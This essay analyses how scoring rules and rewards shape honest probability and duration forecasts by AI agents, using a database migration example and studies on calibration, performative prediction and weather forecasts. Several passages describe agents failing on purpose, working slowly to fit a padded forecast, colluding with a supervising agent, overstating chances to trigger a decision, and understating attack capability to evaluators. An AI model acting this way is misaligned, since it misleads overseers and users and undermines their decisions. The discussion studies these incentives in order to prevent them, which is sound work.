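Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models with this reward: 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty. They proved that it favours both the answer most likely to be correct and an honest probability for that answer. Their proof covers any proper scoring rule that limits how much more it penalises a success than a failure at the same stated probability. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is at most 1. The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, has no such limit, so no fixed reward for success is always large enough to offset the difference.

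Qwen2.5-7B was trained in separate runs on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. The table compares the paper's reward with the usual reward for correct answers alone.

| Test | Accuracy, usual reward | Accuracy, combined reward | Calibration error, usual reward | Calibration error, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0 percent | 62.1 percent | 0.37 | 0.03 |
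| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9 percent | 56.2 percent | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9 percent | 72.7 percent | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Five other datasets, after mathematics training | 52.5 percent | 50.9 percent | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Calibration improved greatly with little or no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model did more than lower all its forecasts. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its own uncertainty cut its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. But the error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at more than 20 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

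In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed a model failing on purpose, which Damani and colleagues had not. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Brier or logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell to at most 0.03 percent on every dataset. They also doubled the Brier penalty, which creates the same incentives as setting k to 0.5. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, this lowered accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some articles removed from 63 to 53 percent on easy questions, from 43 to 23 on medium ones and from 21 to 10 on hard ones. This is roughly the selective failure that the theory predicts. With the reward used by Damani and colleagues, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of its level under the usual reward.

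However, the incentive alone doesn't determine what a model learns. The doubled penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems, even hard ones that the model usually failed, but it reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another set. In some cases, the model answered "Unknown" and stated a confidence of 0. That is harmless in a quiz, but an agent that learned to give up this way might abandon a live migration halfway.

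Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that still favour an honest probability but penalize errors in one direction more. Under one of them, a model with a 50 percent chance of being right loses about 1.7 times as much by stating 70 percent as by stating 30. A perfect learner would still state 50 percent, but real models learn imperfectly, and those trained with such rewards tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. A designer can therefore make overconfidence less likely without rewarding deliberate bias.

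### Padding a forecast and working slowly

An agent can also make a forecast of duration come true by working slowly. Suppose the company scores the agent by the loss function from the maintenance window, which assigns 9 units per minute of overrun and 1 per idle minute. If the agent forecasts 79 minutes and is ready after 60, it can avoid a penalty of 19 units by waiting. It would do even better by forecasting three hours every time and always finishing exactly on schedule.

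Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, studied this problem in software firms. In their model, a worker tells a manager what they know about a task, and the manager predicts how long it will take. The worker then does the task and can take longer than necessary but can't go faster than their best. The company sees only the prediction and the finishing time, and uses them to score both people. Bacon and colleagues wanted a scoring system with four properties:

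1. The worker shares information honestly.
2. The manager predicts the mean duration at full effort.
3. The worker works at full effort.
4. The two can't raise their combined score by colluding.

A plausible scoring system fails this test. Suppose the worker scores twice the predicted time minus the actual time, which rewards speed, and the manager loses the square of the prediction error. For a migration that takes 60 minutes on average, an honest worker scores 60 on average and the manager loses 225, the variance of the duration. If they agree to predict 90 minutes and the worker delays finishing until then, the worker scores 90 and the manager loses almost nothing. The worker gains because each minute added to the prediction earns two points, while each minute of waiting loses only one.

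Bacon and colleagues proved that a system has all four properties when it meets two conditions. First, neither the worker's score nor the combined score may rise when the task takes longer, whatever the prediction. Second, the worker and the manager must each expect their best score when the prediction equals the mean. If no migration takes more than 120 minutes, one suitable score for both is

C − (predicted − actual)² − (240 × actual − actual²),

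where C is a constant. Suppose they have predicted 90 minutes and the migration is ready after 60. Waiting until 90 removes a squared error of 900 but raises the last penalty by 2,700. As with the reward for success, the score has to value good work more than the accuracy the agent could gain by working badly. The company still has to add its own margin, because the score elicits the mean of 60 minutes and not the 79 it should reserve.

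Forecasts that change during the work are harder to score. If the company averages the scores of all forecasts, the agent can make many just before it finishes, when it knows the answer. If the company asks for a forecast at fixed intervals, the agent may work slowly to fit in another one. Bacon and colleagues left this problem open.

Their work grew out of a system at IBM, which had compared managers' predictions with completion times since 2009 and recognized the top scorers. That system had none of the four properties, and its records suggested some collusion, though much of the data was self-reported. Two AI agents, one doing the work and one supervising it, could learn to collude in the same way.

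### When the forecast itself changes the outcome

Even an agent that always does its best can influence the outcome through its forecast. A confident forecast might persuade the company to assign more engineers to the migration, and a gloomy one might lead it to withdraw them. Suppose that if the agent states a probability q, the chance of success becomes

f(q) = 0.64 + 0.2q.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it, and uses this as its standard of honesty. For example, a forecast of 80 percent is a fixed point if stating it produces an 80 percent chance of success.

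Under the Brier score, however, the agent does best by stating 90 percent. The chance of success rises to 82 percent, so the forecast is 8 points too high, but the expected penalty falls from 0.160 to 0.154. The agent accepts some inaccuracy because outcomes closer to certain are easier to forecast. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives the size of the error:

q − f(q) = s × (q − 0.5),

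where s is the number of points by which the chance moves for each point of forecast. Here, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. For a forecast of success or failure, the general bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove for the Brier score limits the error to this size, so it can never exceed half of s. With s at 0.2, the forecast can be wrong by at most 10 points.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyses the case where the chance of success moves towards the forecast, as it does here. An agent that thinks success is likely overstates that chance, and one that thinks failure is likely understates it. Neither bias depends on how bad a failure would be. In the paper's other model, an extreme forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when supporters of an election favourite stay at home. The biases then reverse, so an agent might understate a likely success to stop the engineers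 from relaxing.

Chan proved that in both models, no strictly proper scoring rule makes an honest forecast optimal unless the outcome is certain or its chance is exactly 50 percent. Audits that are more likely to punish larger misstatements reduce the error but don't eliminate it. He suggests paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying on audits alone, but the auditor would then need to know the right forecast, and Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm this way.

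Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for forecasts with two possible outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But the rule must penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

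Changing how the forecaster learns works better. The forecaster can treat each result as given and adjust its next forecast to match, without considering how the forecast affects the score. In the migration example, a first forecast of 50 percent produces a 74 percent chance of success. A forecast of 74 percent then produces a 78.8 percent chance, and the forecasts converge on 80 percent.

An honest forecaster may still have several forecasts to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose readers withdraw their money if it forecasts a bank run. In their example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all fixed points. The Brier score favours 10 and 90 percent equally, although depositors would much prefer 10. The gradual method would reach 10 percent from a first forecast of 50, and 90 percent from a first forecast of 70. This makes it a poor way to choose, because the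 bank's survival would depend on the first forecast.

### Forecasters who care about the decision

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011), a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or at a banquet hall that belongs to the forecaster's relative. A proper scoring rule may not stop the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain, because a small exaggeration lowers the forecaster's expected score only slightly and can change the mayor's decision.

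The same thing can happen with the migration. The company will start it only if the agent states at least a 90 percent chance of success, and the agent's best estimate is 80 percent. Stating 90 percent raises the agent's expected Brier penalty by only 0.1² = 0.01. If the agent gains more than 0.01 whenever the company starts, perhaps because its provider charges per migration, it will overstate the chance.

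Boutilier's solution is to subtract from the agent's score whatever the agent gains from the decision. If starting is worth 0.05 to the agent, the company deducts 0.05 whenever it starts, so the agent no longer has a stake in the decision. He proved that every reward that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the agent's stake in the decision. If the company underestimates the stake by 0.0025, the agent can gain by overstating its chances by up to 5 percentage points. The harm is limited because the overstatement can only change decisions about tasks already close to the threshold.

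If the company declines a migration, no one finds out whether it would have succeeded, whereas the mayor learns whether it rained wherever the ceremony takes place. Suppose the agent receives a Brier penalty only for migrations that go ahead. If its best estimate is 95 percent and it reports that honestly, its expected penalty is 0.0475. If it reports 89 percent instead, the company declines, the agent avoids the penalty, and nobody can show that the forecast was too low.

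Adding a reward of 1 for success, which prevented deliberate failure, now gives the agent a reason to overstate its chance of success. Suppose its best estimate is 80 percent. If it reports that honestly, the company declines and the agent gets nothing. If it reports 90 percent, the company starts, and the agent's expected payoff is 0.8 from the reward minus a 0.17 penalty for forecast error, or 0.63, while the company loses 1 unit on average.

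The company can avoid both problems by giving the agent the company's own gains and losses, 1 for a success and −9 for a failure, in addition to the Brier penalty. The agent then loses more than 1 unit on average if it starts a migration with an 80 percent chance of success, so it has no reason to overstate that chance. It gains 0.45 on average from a migration with a 95 percent chance, so it has no reason to understate that one. It would still prefer to avoid migrations with a chance between 90 and 91 percent, but the company has little to gain from those. This design puts the unequal gains and losses in the reward for the result and scores the forecast separately with a proper scoring rule.

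Low forecasts still go untested because the company declines those migrations. Boutilier assumes that the outcome is always observed, but other researchers have studied what happens when it isn't. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a proposal that the decision-maker act partly at random. For example, the company could try one in twenty declined migrations, chosen at random, and multiply the Brier penalty on those by twenty. On average, this gives the same penalty as testing them all, so an agent whose best estimate is 95 percent would expect a penalty of 0.051 for stating 89 percent and 0.0475 for stating 95 percent. Given the stakes, the company should run the trials on a copy of the database, as long as the copy is about as hard to migrate as the original.

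### Calibrated forecasts that mislead

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can serve its own interests at the user's expense. Suppose the agent's provider earns a fee for each migration the company starts. Of 100 migrations, 50 have a 95 percent chance of success and 50 have an 80 percent chance. With honest forecasts, the company starts the 50 safer ones and gains 25 units on average.

The provider can instead state 90 percent for all 50 of the safer migrations and 25 of the riskier ones. On average, 67.5 of these 75 succeed, which is 90 percent. It states 80 percent for the remaining 25, which is also correct. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the company now starts 75 migrations and gains nothing on average. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that calibration guarantees only that users do no worse than if they knew just the base rate. A company that knew only the base rate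 of 87.5 percent would have declined every migration and also gained nothing.

*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) works out the best strategy for such a provider when users take forecasts at face value and tolerate a small calibration error. If users tolerate an average error of 2 percentage points, the provider can forecast a 90 percent chance of success for 95 of the 100 migrations. About 88 percent of those succeed, and the company loses 20 units.

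| Provider's strategy | Average calibration error | Migrations started | Company's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Mixes risky migrations with safe ones | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Mixes them and uses the tolerated error | 2 points | 95 | −20 |

Feng and Tang prove that when the provider's gain depends only on the user's action, the provider has an optimal strategy in which high forecasts may be too high, low forecasts may be too low, and those in the middle are calibrated. In the migration example, only the top forecast is wrong, because the provider has nothing to gain from making low forecasts lower. Feng and Tang also construct a case in which a somewhat larger tolerance for calibration error helps the user, so a stricter limit doesn't always protect users better.

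An auditor could detect the mixing by measuring discrimination, but only if they knew what AUROC the provider could achieve. The provider's AUROC is 0.67 with honest forecasts and falls to 0.59 when it mixes the migrations without any calibration error. A provider with less information could have an AUROC of 0.59 with honest forecasts.

Rewarding an agent for low calibration error can also encourage dishonest forecasts. Suppose an agent has given ten tasks an 80 percent chance, only six succeeded, and it is now certain that the next task will succeed. If it states 80 percent anyway, the success brings its record at that level closer to 80 percent, whereas an honest 100 percent would leave the earlier error in place. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, report that most calibration measures can reward dishonest forecasts. They prove that any reasonable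 measure that protects all users has this flaw, but that the problem largely disappears if the true chances vary slightly at random. A proper scoring rule applied to each forecast separately avoids this problem.

### When users undo a known margin

A deliberate margin also affects how people interpret later forecasts. Suppose a migration takes 60 minutes on average. The company asks the agent for the mean duration and adds 19 minutes itself, so it wants to reserve 79 minutes. The agent would rather have 89, because its designer penalizes it for overruns but not for idle time.

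| Step | Agent's forecast | Company's correction | Time reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adds 10 minutes | 70 | 0 | 89 |
| The company notices and subtracts 10 | 70 | −10 | 79 |
| The agent adds another 10 | 80 | −10 | 89 |
| The company subtracts another 10 | 80 | −20 | 79 |

The agent wants to add 10 minutes more than the company subtracts, and the company wants to subtract everything the agent adds, so they never settle on an amount. Each increase helps the agent only until the company adjusts, and it makes the forecasts less accurate for a newcomer who takes them at face value. If the company never allows more than three hours, the agent may eventually forecast three hours for everything, which would make its forecasts useless. Boutilier likewise warns that a decision-maker who tries to correct for an expert's bias may end up unsure what the expert believes.

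If the agent and the company want the same amount of time reserved, their adjustments to the forecast can stabilize. For example, if the agent always adds 10 minutes and the company always subtracts 10, the adjustments cancel out, so the agent's margin does no harm but has no benefit.

A company can correct for a margin in the agent's forecasts only if the margin is stable, known and reversible. If the agent adds 20 minutes to half its forecasts and nothing to the rest, a company that subtracts the average margin of 10 minutes will reserve 10 minutes too many half the time and 10 too few the other half. Its expected loss is about 32 units, compared with 26 for honest forecasts. The company also needs enough results to estimate the margin. Its estimate would typically be off by about 7 minutes after five migrations and about 3 minutes after 20.

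Some adjustments destroy information. If an agent divides the odds by nine, users can multiply them back. But if a cautious agent caps its forecasts at 60 percent, it will give the same forecast for a migration with an 80 percent chance of success as for one with a 95 percent chance, and the company won't know which to start.

A correction can also remain in place after the bias it was meant to fix is gone. Suppose the provider releases a new model that forecasts honestly, but the company keeps subtracting 10 minutes. The company will reserve 69 minutes instead of 79, and its expected loss will rise from 26 units to 34.

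## What an honest report of a cautious forecast must say

A company can allow for a margin only if it knows the margin is there, so an agent should state what quantity each of its numbers represents. Whoever requests the forecast should also specify the quantity, as Gneiting recommends. He quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who noticed that people ask forecasters for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Some forecasters then give a mean, others a median, and those who consider one kind of error worse give another quantile.

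For the database migration, the agent can accurately report "79 minutes, which one migration in ten will exceed", but not "I expect 79 minutes", because it expects 60. The company can check either statement against its records. Over 100 migrations, about ten should take longer than 79 minutes, and the average should be close to 60.

Even "90 percent sure" is ambiguous. An agent could mean a limit of 79 minutes, which 90 percent of migrations finish within, or a limit of 85 minutes, the top of a range from about 35 to 85 minutes that leaves out 5 percent of migrations at each end.

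Naming the quantity doesn't always make a forecast easy to check. Suppose the company asks for the average duration of the slowest tenth of migrations, which is about 86 minutes. This kind of average is called conditional value-at-risk, and financial firms often use it. Gneiting proves that no scoring function for a single number always rewards an honest report of it. He also describes a plan by the US Census Bureau to judge its population estimates by both squared error and percentage error. The two measures reward different quantities, so no single estimate can be best on both. For forecasting competitions, he recommends letting people submit a separate number for each quantity, and an agent can do the same in its reports.

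### What people mean by an estimate

In *Time Predictions* (2018), Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe asking software developers how long a programming task would take and, immediately afterwards, what they meant by their answer. All the developers had the same task and instructions.

| What the developer meant | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The time needed if nothing unexpected goes wrong | 37 percent |
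| The most likely time | 27 percent |
| The median | 5 percent |
| A time that is very likely to be enough | 9 percent |
| Didn't know | 22 percent |

These quantities can differ widely. In the book's example of a drive to work, the most likely time is 30 minutes, the median is 36 minutes, and the 90 percent quantile is 55 minutes. A driver who allows only 30 minutes will be late about 70 percent of the time.

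Vague wording also causes confusion. Someone who says a job "can be finished in five days" tends to mean that five days is close to the best case, but the listener tends to hear it as a likely outcome. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen recommend attaching a probability to the estimate. Some project managers do this by planning with the "p50", the time that is enough in half of all cases, and budgeting with the "p85", the time that is enough in 85% of them.

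Forecasters who admit to a lot of uncertainty may seem less competent. In another experiment, software professionals compared four developers' forecasts for the same job. 74 percent of them thought the developer who said "between 900 and 1,100 work hours" was the most competent, and 55 percent thought the one who said "between 500 and 1,500" was the least competent, although that forecast was the most likely to be right. If developers train an agent on people's ratings of its answers, it might learn to give ranges that are too narrow. This is easier to catch if the agent states a probability with each range, because the company can count how often the true value falls outside it.

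### Why a lowered chance of success has no such label

A duration can take many values, so an agent can truthfully report many features of its distribution, but a migration either succeeds or fails, so the chance of success determines the whole distribution. Suppose that chance is 80 percent. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the mean is 0.8 and the median is 1. The cautious quantile is the 10 percent quantile, because low values are bad, and it is 0 whenever the chance of failure is at least 10 percent. None of these features equals 31 percent, the figure the agent gets by dividing its odds by nine.

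The quantile of 0 means "plan for a failure". It changes to 1 once the chance of success rises above 90 percent, which is the threshold for acting when failure is nine times as bad as success is good. So declining the migration is the equivalent of reserving 79 minutes, and it doesn't require stating a lower chance of success.

An agent could truthfully describe 31 percent as "a score to compare with 50 percent if failure is nine times as bad as success is good". But that is an instruction for one particular decision, and anyone who reads the 31 percent as the chance of success will be wrong.

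A low figure can have a true label if it is a *lower bound* on an uncertain estimate. An agent with little evidence may not know how often migrations like this one succeed. A lower bound at 90 percent confidence comes from a method whose bounds are no higher than the true success rate at least nine times in ten. To calculate one from a record of s successes in n similar tasks, the agent finds the success rate b that would give a record at least this good only 10 percent of the time:

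P(at least s successes in n tasks, if the success rate is b) = 0.10.

| Record | Observed success rate | Lower bound at 90 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80 percent | 55 percent |
| 80 of 100 | 80 percent | 74 percent |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80 percent | 78 percent |

The lower bound rises towards 80 percent as evidence accumulates, but it doesn't depend on the harm a failure would cause, so it can't justify whatever amount of caution the stakes seem to demand. An agent with 8 successes in 10 could give 31 percent as a lower bound only at 99.8 percent confidence. With a longer record at the same success rate, the bound would be far above 31 percent even at that confidence level.

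The bound is also not the chance that the next migration will succeed. Suppose 47 of 50 similar migrations succeeded, a rate of 94 percent. The lower bound is 87 percent, so a company that compared it with the 90 percent threshold would decline. But if the chance of success is 94 percent, starting gains 0.4 units on average. A Bayesian who began by thinking every success rate equally likely would estimate 92 percent and would also start.

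The calculation also assumes that past tasks resemble the next one and that their results are independent. Records from small databases don't provide a bound for a very large one. An agent without a record could guess a bound, but it would probably be too confident, as agents were when Ouyang and colleagues asked them for ranges of token use.

### Who should weigh the costs?

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether people who report evidence can leave it to others to weigh the consequences of error. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that they can't. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch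 of belt buckles has no defects.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign probabilities and let other people make the decisions. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance would suit them all.

Jeffrey's approach works well for an agent that reports to a person. The agent says 80 percent, and the company declines the live migration but goes ahead with a rehearsal. Rudner had anticipated this approach and objected that a scientist who states a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that being 80 percent confident of something doesn't require accepting a further claim about one's confidence.

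Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists make judgments that depend on the consequences of error long before they calculate a probability. In one of her examples, research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists had to classify unclear slides of rat livers.

An agent faces similar choices when past results are ambiguous. Suppose its records show 88 clear successes, 8 clear failures and 4 migrations that finished with unexplained warnings. The success rate is 88 percent if the agent counts those four as failures and 92 percent if it counts them as successes. At 92 percent, the company should start the migration.

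Douglas allows the consequences of error to influence how scientists handle uncertainty, but not to serve as evidence for a claim. On this view, an agent could count the four unclear cases as failures because missing a real failure would be worse, but it couldn't turn a clear success into a failure for the same reason. Even the permitted choice would build a judgment about which error is worse into the estimate, and a user who judged differently couldn't remove it. It would be better to report "88 to 92 percent, depending on four unclear cases". Gregor Betz recommends this kind of hedging in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013).

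An agent can't list every judgment of this kind, so Douglas is right that some will remain. The stakes can also properly affect how much work the agent puts into a forecast. If a wrong forecast could lead to lost customer records, the agent has good reason to run three more rehearsals. The extra evidence makes the estimate more precise without pushing it in a direction chosen beforehand.

Rudner's argument applies more directly to an agent working alone overnight. It must start the migration or leave it, and either choice involves weighing how bad a mistake would be. But that judgment can go into the agent's threshold for acting, preferably one the company set in advance, and the agent can still record its estimate as 80 percent. Rudner shows that someone must make the judgment, but not that it belongs in the probability.

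### The wet bias in rain forecasts

Weather forecasts are a well-known example of public probabilities that err towards caution. Meteorologists call overstating the chance of rain a *wet bias*. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), Bickel and Kim measured this bias for the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster. They compared about 169,000 forecasts, collected for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006, with rainfall records.

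When the channel forecast a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5 percent of the time. Same-day forecasts were about 5 points too high on average, and almost 9 points too high between April and September. But same-day and next-day forecasts between 40 and 90 percent were mostly well calibrated, so the channel wasn't raising every forecast.

In a passage from his book that Econlib reproduces, the statistician and writer Nate Silver calls most commercial weather forecasts biased, "and probably deliberately so". Viewers forgive a forecast of rain when the day turns out fine, but they are angry when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Curry (2012), in *the weatherman is not a moron*, quotes an article by Silver in which Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, said that without bias "we'd probably be in trouble".

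Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose on their study, suggest a different cause. The channel's forecasters changed the chance of rain indirectly, by editing a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest adjustment to the numbers that would fit the new words. The program treated any chance up to 29 percent as dry, so it may have barely distinguished 0 from 20 percent. Both explanations could be true, since a broadcaster that got few complaints about fine days would have had little reason to fix the program.

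The bias was smaller a few years later. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), Bickel, Floehr and Kim examined about 4.5 million Weather Channel forecasts made between November 2008 and October 2010. The forecasts averaged about 1 point too low. Next-day forecasts were still about 3 points too high in the cooler half of the year, but less than 1 point too high in the warmer half. The study left out same-day forecasts, which had the largest short-range bias in the earlier data, so it can't show whether that bias persisted.

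One distortion was certainly deliberate. The channel avoided forecasting a 50 percent chance of rain because it thought viewers would take this to mean that it didn't know. But it rained in only about 22 percent of the periods studied, so 50 percent would have been a strong warning. Eight days ahead, the channel's most common forecast was 60 percent, which it gave for more than a fifth of the periods that stayed dry. Bickel and colleagues conclude that the policy made the forecasts worse.

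Even if a wet bias pleases most viewers, it harms those who pay for precautions. Suppose hiring a tent for a garden party costs 1 unit and rain without a tent would cost 8. The tent is worth hiring if the chance of rain is above 12.5 percent, so a host who hears "20 percent" will hire one. If the true chance is 5.5 percent, going without would cost 0.44 units on average, so the biased forecast costs the host an extra 0.56 units on average.

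### Can a distorted forecast help people?

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that a distorted probability can help. In its experiment, 300 people with no medical training estimated the chance that white blood cells in photographs were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised first with the correct answers and then with an AI's predictions, and finally worked without help.

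All participants saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94 percent of the time, but a third of them saw each of three versions:

- The original probabilities were too close to 50 percent for such an accurate system, because the researchers who built it had trained it on people's judgments.
- The recalibrated probabilities matched its accuracy, so more than 80 percent of them were at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent.
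- The third version gave only its classification of each cell, with no probability.

Only the people who had seen the original, badly calibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Their average calibration error fell by 4.6 percentage points. Beginners tend to be too sure of their answers, and these participants became less sure. They didn't become better than the other groups at telling which cells were difficult, and accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 points in all three groups.

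The experiment took place in one session, and the result may not apply to experts, to other tasks or even to the same people a week later. It also provides little support for lowering an agent's forecasts of success, because the AI's probabilities were too close to 50 percent in both directions. An agent that copied this pattern might lower an 80 percent forecast of success to 65, but it would also raise a 20 percent forecast to 35, which would be reckless before a dangerous task.

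Earlier research supports a distortion in the opposite direction. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), cited in the 2026 paper, found that people could make more accurate decisions with an AI's advice when the AI expressed too much confidence, because they trusted it more. This can happen when people give good advice too little weight. Suppose a manager knows nothing about a task, starts from 50 percent and averages that figure with the agent's forecast. If the agent accurately forecasts 80 percent, the manager's estimate is 65 percent, and the manager declines a task with a threshold of 70. If the agent inflates its forecast to 95 percent, the manager's estimate is 72.5 percent, and the manager correctly starts the task.

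Exaggeration may help a manager who trusts an agent too little, and understatement may help a beginner who is too confident. But one number can't do both, and the agent usually won't know which kind of person is reading it. The agent can also address the manager's distrust honestly, by showing that 80 percent of its tasks with this forecast succeed, which gives the manager a reason to stop averaging.

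*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* itself rejects secret distortion. It says that the calibrated probability should remain available, and that anyone who alters it for teaching should disclose the change and its purpose. A trainee could then practise with softened probabilities, while a doctor treating a patient would see the calibrated ones.

### Consent, trust and evaluation

Some people want a distorted number. Just as they may set a clock five minutes fast to avoid being late, they could ask an agent to add 20 minutes to every duration. This deceives nobody as long as everyone who uses the number knows about the margin. But if an agent secretly lowers its forecast to 31 percent to stop a migration, it takes the decision away from the company. The company might have had a good reason to accept the risk, such as a failing server that the agent didn't know about.

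A hidden margin is also hard to keep secret, and users who discover it may distrust forecasts that never had one. A viewer who learns that the Weather Channel's "20 percent" meant about 5 could easily dismiss an accurate 20 percent from another forecaster. If the company discovers that an agent lowers its forecasts only for live migrations, it may start to doubt the agent's forecasts for rehearsals too.

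Deliberate pessimism creates a different danger when evaluators are testing what an agent can do. AI developers and government institutes test whether models could carry out harmful tasks, such as breaking into computer systems. A low forecast may seem cautious to a user, but it is reckless in these tests because underestimating the model is the worse error. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of completing an attack but reports 31 percent, and the evaluators require extra safeguards for anything above 50 percent. They would then leave out safeguards they need.

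Evaluators should measure success directly where they can, but some tests are too expensive or dangerous to run in full. A model's forecasts of its own success could help evaluators decide which of those tests to try. The forecasts would be less useful if the model habitually understated its success, even if developers had introduced that bias only to protect customers.

### What developers ask of their models

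Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave, asks Claude to be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning". It also tells Claude not to deliberately create false impressions through technically true statements. That would rule out telling a company that the chance of success is "at least 31 percent" when the best estimate is 80 percent, which is true but suggests that the agent expects to fail. An agent that reports a lower bound should therefore also give its best estimate and the confidence level.

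OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced that OpenAI had reorganized the Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". According to the same summary, models should consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. An agent can do all of this by reporting 80 percent, explaining why it recommends waiting and leaving the decision to the company.

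Broad values like these still leave room for mistakes in difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and criticizes many of its new examples for having answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. An agent that adds a margin to protect a user faces a harder case, because care for the user and honesty can seem to conflict. The agent can satisfy both by reporting the margin separately.

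### A model report for the migration

For the database migration, suppose the agent's record contains 100 similar migrations, of which 80 succeeded, and the company has provided the cost ratios. The agent could report:

| Item | What the agent reports |
|---|---|
| Chance of success | Best estimate: 80 percent. Lower bound on the success rate, at 90 percent confidence: 74 percent. |
| Expected duration | 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15. |
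| Cautious quantile | 79 minutes. One migration in ten will take longer. |
| Assumed costs | A failure loses nine times what a success gains. A minute of overrun is nine times as bad as an idle minute. Waiting has no cost. |
| Recommendation | Don't start tonight, because the chance of success is below the 90 percent that these costs require. If you decide to start anyway, reserve 79 minutes. |
| What would change the recommendation | A failure that would lose less than four times what a success gains, or a delay that would lose more than a success gains. |

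A manager who disagrees with the assumed harm of an overrun or of idle time can change it without asking for a new forecast. For example, if a minute of overrun is only four times as bad as an idle minute, the company should reserve the 80 percent quantile, which is about 73 minutes. The average is still 60 minutes and the chance of success is still 80 percent.

If the agent has room for only one line, it can write, "The migration has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, which is too low if failure is nine times as bad as success is good. If you start anyway, reserving 79 minutes will be enough nine times in ten."
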